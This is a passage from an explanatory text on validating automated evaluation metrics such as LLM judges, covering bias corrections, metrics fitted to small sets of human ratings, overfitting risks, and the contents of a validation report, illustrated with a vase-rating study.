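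The error rates are also uncertain. Suppose they came from 100 randomly chosen answers, of which people rated 60 good and 40 bad, and the judge then marked 10,000 more. A pass rate of 60 per cent after the Rogan–Gladen correction would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. The human ratings alone would give a margin of about 10 points, and using the judge as a control variate would reduce it to 8. The Rogan–Gladen correction does worse because it doesn't use the number of good answers among the 100.

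Researchers with a random sample of rated answers should use the control variate. The error-rate correction is more useful when they have deliberately collected extra bad answers, because the sample's pass rate then doesn't estimate the overall pass rate. A corrected rate below 0 or above 100 per cent can result from sampling error, but it may also mean that the error rates don't apply to the new answers.

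### Metrics fitted to a few ratings

The more closely a metric correlates with human ratings, the fewer ratings a project needs, so it makes sense to build the metric from whatever ratings the project already has. *AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that does this with fewer than 100 ratings. A language model writes 17 candidate judges for the task, and the program adds existing metrics from a bank of 48. It keeps the 30 candidates that look most relevant, fits a regression to the human ratings, and combines the five with the largest weights.

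With Qwen3-32B as the language model, the result had a higher Kendall's tau with human ratings than every alternative on all five tasks. Most of the gains were small. On simplified sentences, its tau was 0.32, compared with 0.29 for an ordinary prompted judge, which means it put about one more pair in 100 in the right order. The gain on product descriptions was larger, from 0.27 to 0.38. With GPT-4o-mini, the method failed on travel plans, with a tau of −0.03 compared with 0.20 for the ordinary judge.

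The reported confidence intervals understate the uncertainty in these results. They cover variation between repeated runs but not the choice of test items, which is why the existing metrics have intervals of ±0.00. The travel collection has only 72 plans, and the program used 37 of them for fitting. With at most 35 left for testing, sampling error alone could move tau by more than 0.2 in either direction.

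In three larger collections, performance levelled off at about 80 ratings. With fewer ratings, adding the existing metrics sometimes made the result worse, which Ryan and colleagues attribute to chance correlations. For travel plans, the program had 30 candidate metrics and only 37 ratings, so it risked overfitting, as Mather's models of small genres did. Both used partial least squares, which limits overfitting but can't eliminate it.

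A metric can also be fitted to accidental features of its examples. Ryan and colleagues had an airline-booking agent attempt 25 tasks eight times each, and fitted metrics to its success or failure. The 200 examples covered only 25 tasks, and they warn that such metrics may reflect quirks of the data rather than the agent's quality. Using the metrics to improve the agent nevertheless raised its success rate on 25 new tasks from 60 to 72 per cent, while optimising for actual success raised it to 68 per cent. That difference is one task, so the result is encouraging evidence that the fitted metrics were useful, but not that they were better than the real measure of success.

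The ratings used to fit a metric should not also be used to correct its average. A regression makes the average error on its own training ratings zero, so a correction computed from those ratings would be zero even if the metric were badly biased on other objects. Because fitting requires separate ratings, a small project can need more ratings with a fitted metric than without one. A fitted metric with an r of 0.50 reduces the number of ratings needed by a quarter, so using 80 ratings for fitting lowers the total only if the project would otherwise have needed more than 320.

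### What a validation report should state

A validation report should give readers enough information to decide whether the evidence applies to their own use of the metric. The table shows what such a report might look like for Hübner and Ufken's test of Birkhoff's measure, if a shop were considering using the measure to choose between vases.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Choosing which of two vases customers will like better |
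| Metric | Birkhoff's 1933 rules for vases, allowing 1% for rounding; nothing fitted to the ratings |
| Objects | 25 drawn outlines, all variations on one S shape |
| Criterion | How much people liked each vase, on a continuous scale converted to 1–100 |
| Raters | 60 people, mostly university students; each rated every vase once |
| Reliability | About 0.42 for one rater and 0.98 for the mean of 60 |
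| Result | Item-level Pearson's r of 0.20 with the mean ratings; 95% interval roughly −0.21 to 0.55 |
| Comparison | One person's ratings correlate at 0.64 with the mean of the others |
| Known faults | Only two distinct scores; no penalty for very narrow necks |
| Not tested | Other shapes, real vases, shoppers, vases designed to maximise the measure |
| Conclusion | Not supported for this use; asking one person would work better |

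The entry on raters should say who or what produced each label. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports that human experts scored only 15 of the 54 collections of code in its reference set, and that a model calibrated against those experts labelled the other 39. A reader who knew only the total would overestimate the human evidence. With 15 items, even a correlation of 0.80 has a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.49 to 0.93.

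The report should also say how many metrics, prompts and settings the researcher tried before choosing one. If someone tests 20 unrelated and worthless formulas on 25 vases, the best will have a correlation of almost 0.4 with the human ratings on average. The reported result should therefore come from fresh data. If the metric will be used on new kinds of object, that data should include whole domains left out of the fitting.

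A report on an automated grader should give the exact model version, the prompt and the variation between repeated runs. Ryan and colleagues found that metrics built with one language model worked less well when run with another, so a metric needs retesting when the model version changes. If developers will use the metric to train a model or select outputs, the report should include human ratings of the optimised outputs, or state that nobody has collected any.

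A shop choosing between two vases needs the metric's pairwise accuracy, while a researcher planning a survey needs its r² with single ratings. Publishing every individual rating alongside the metric's scores lets readers calculate either figure and lets other researchers test new metrics on the same objects.
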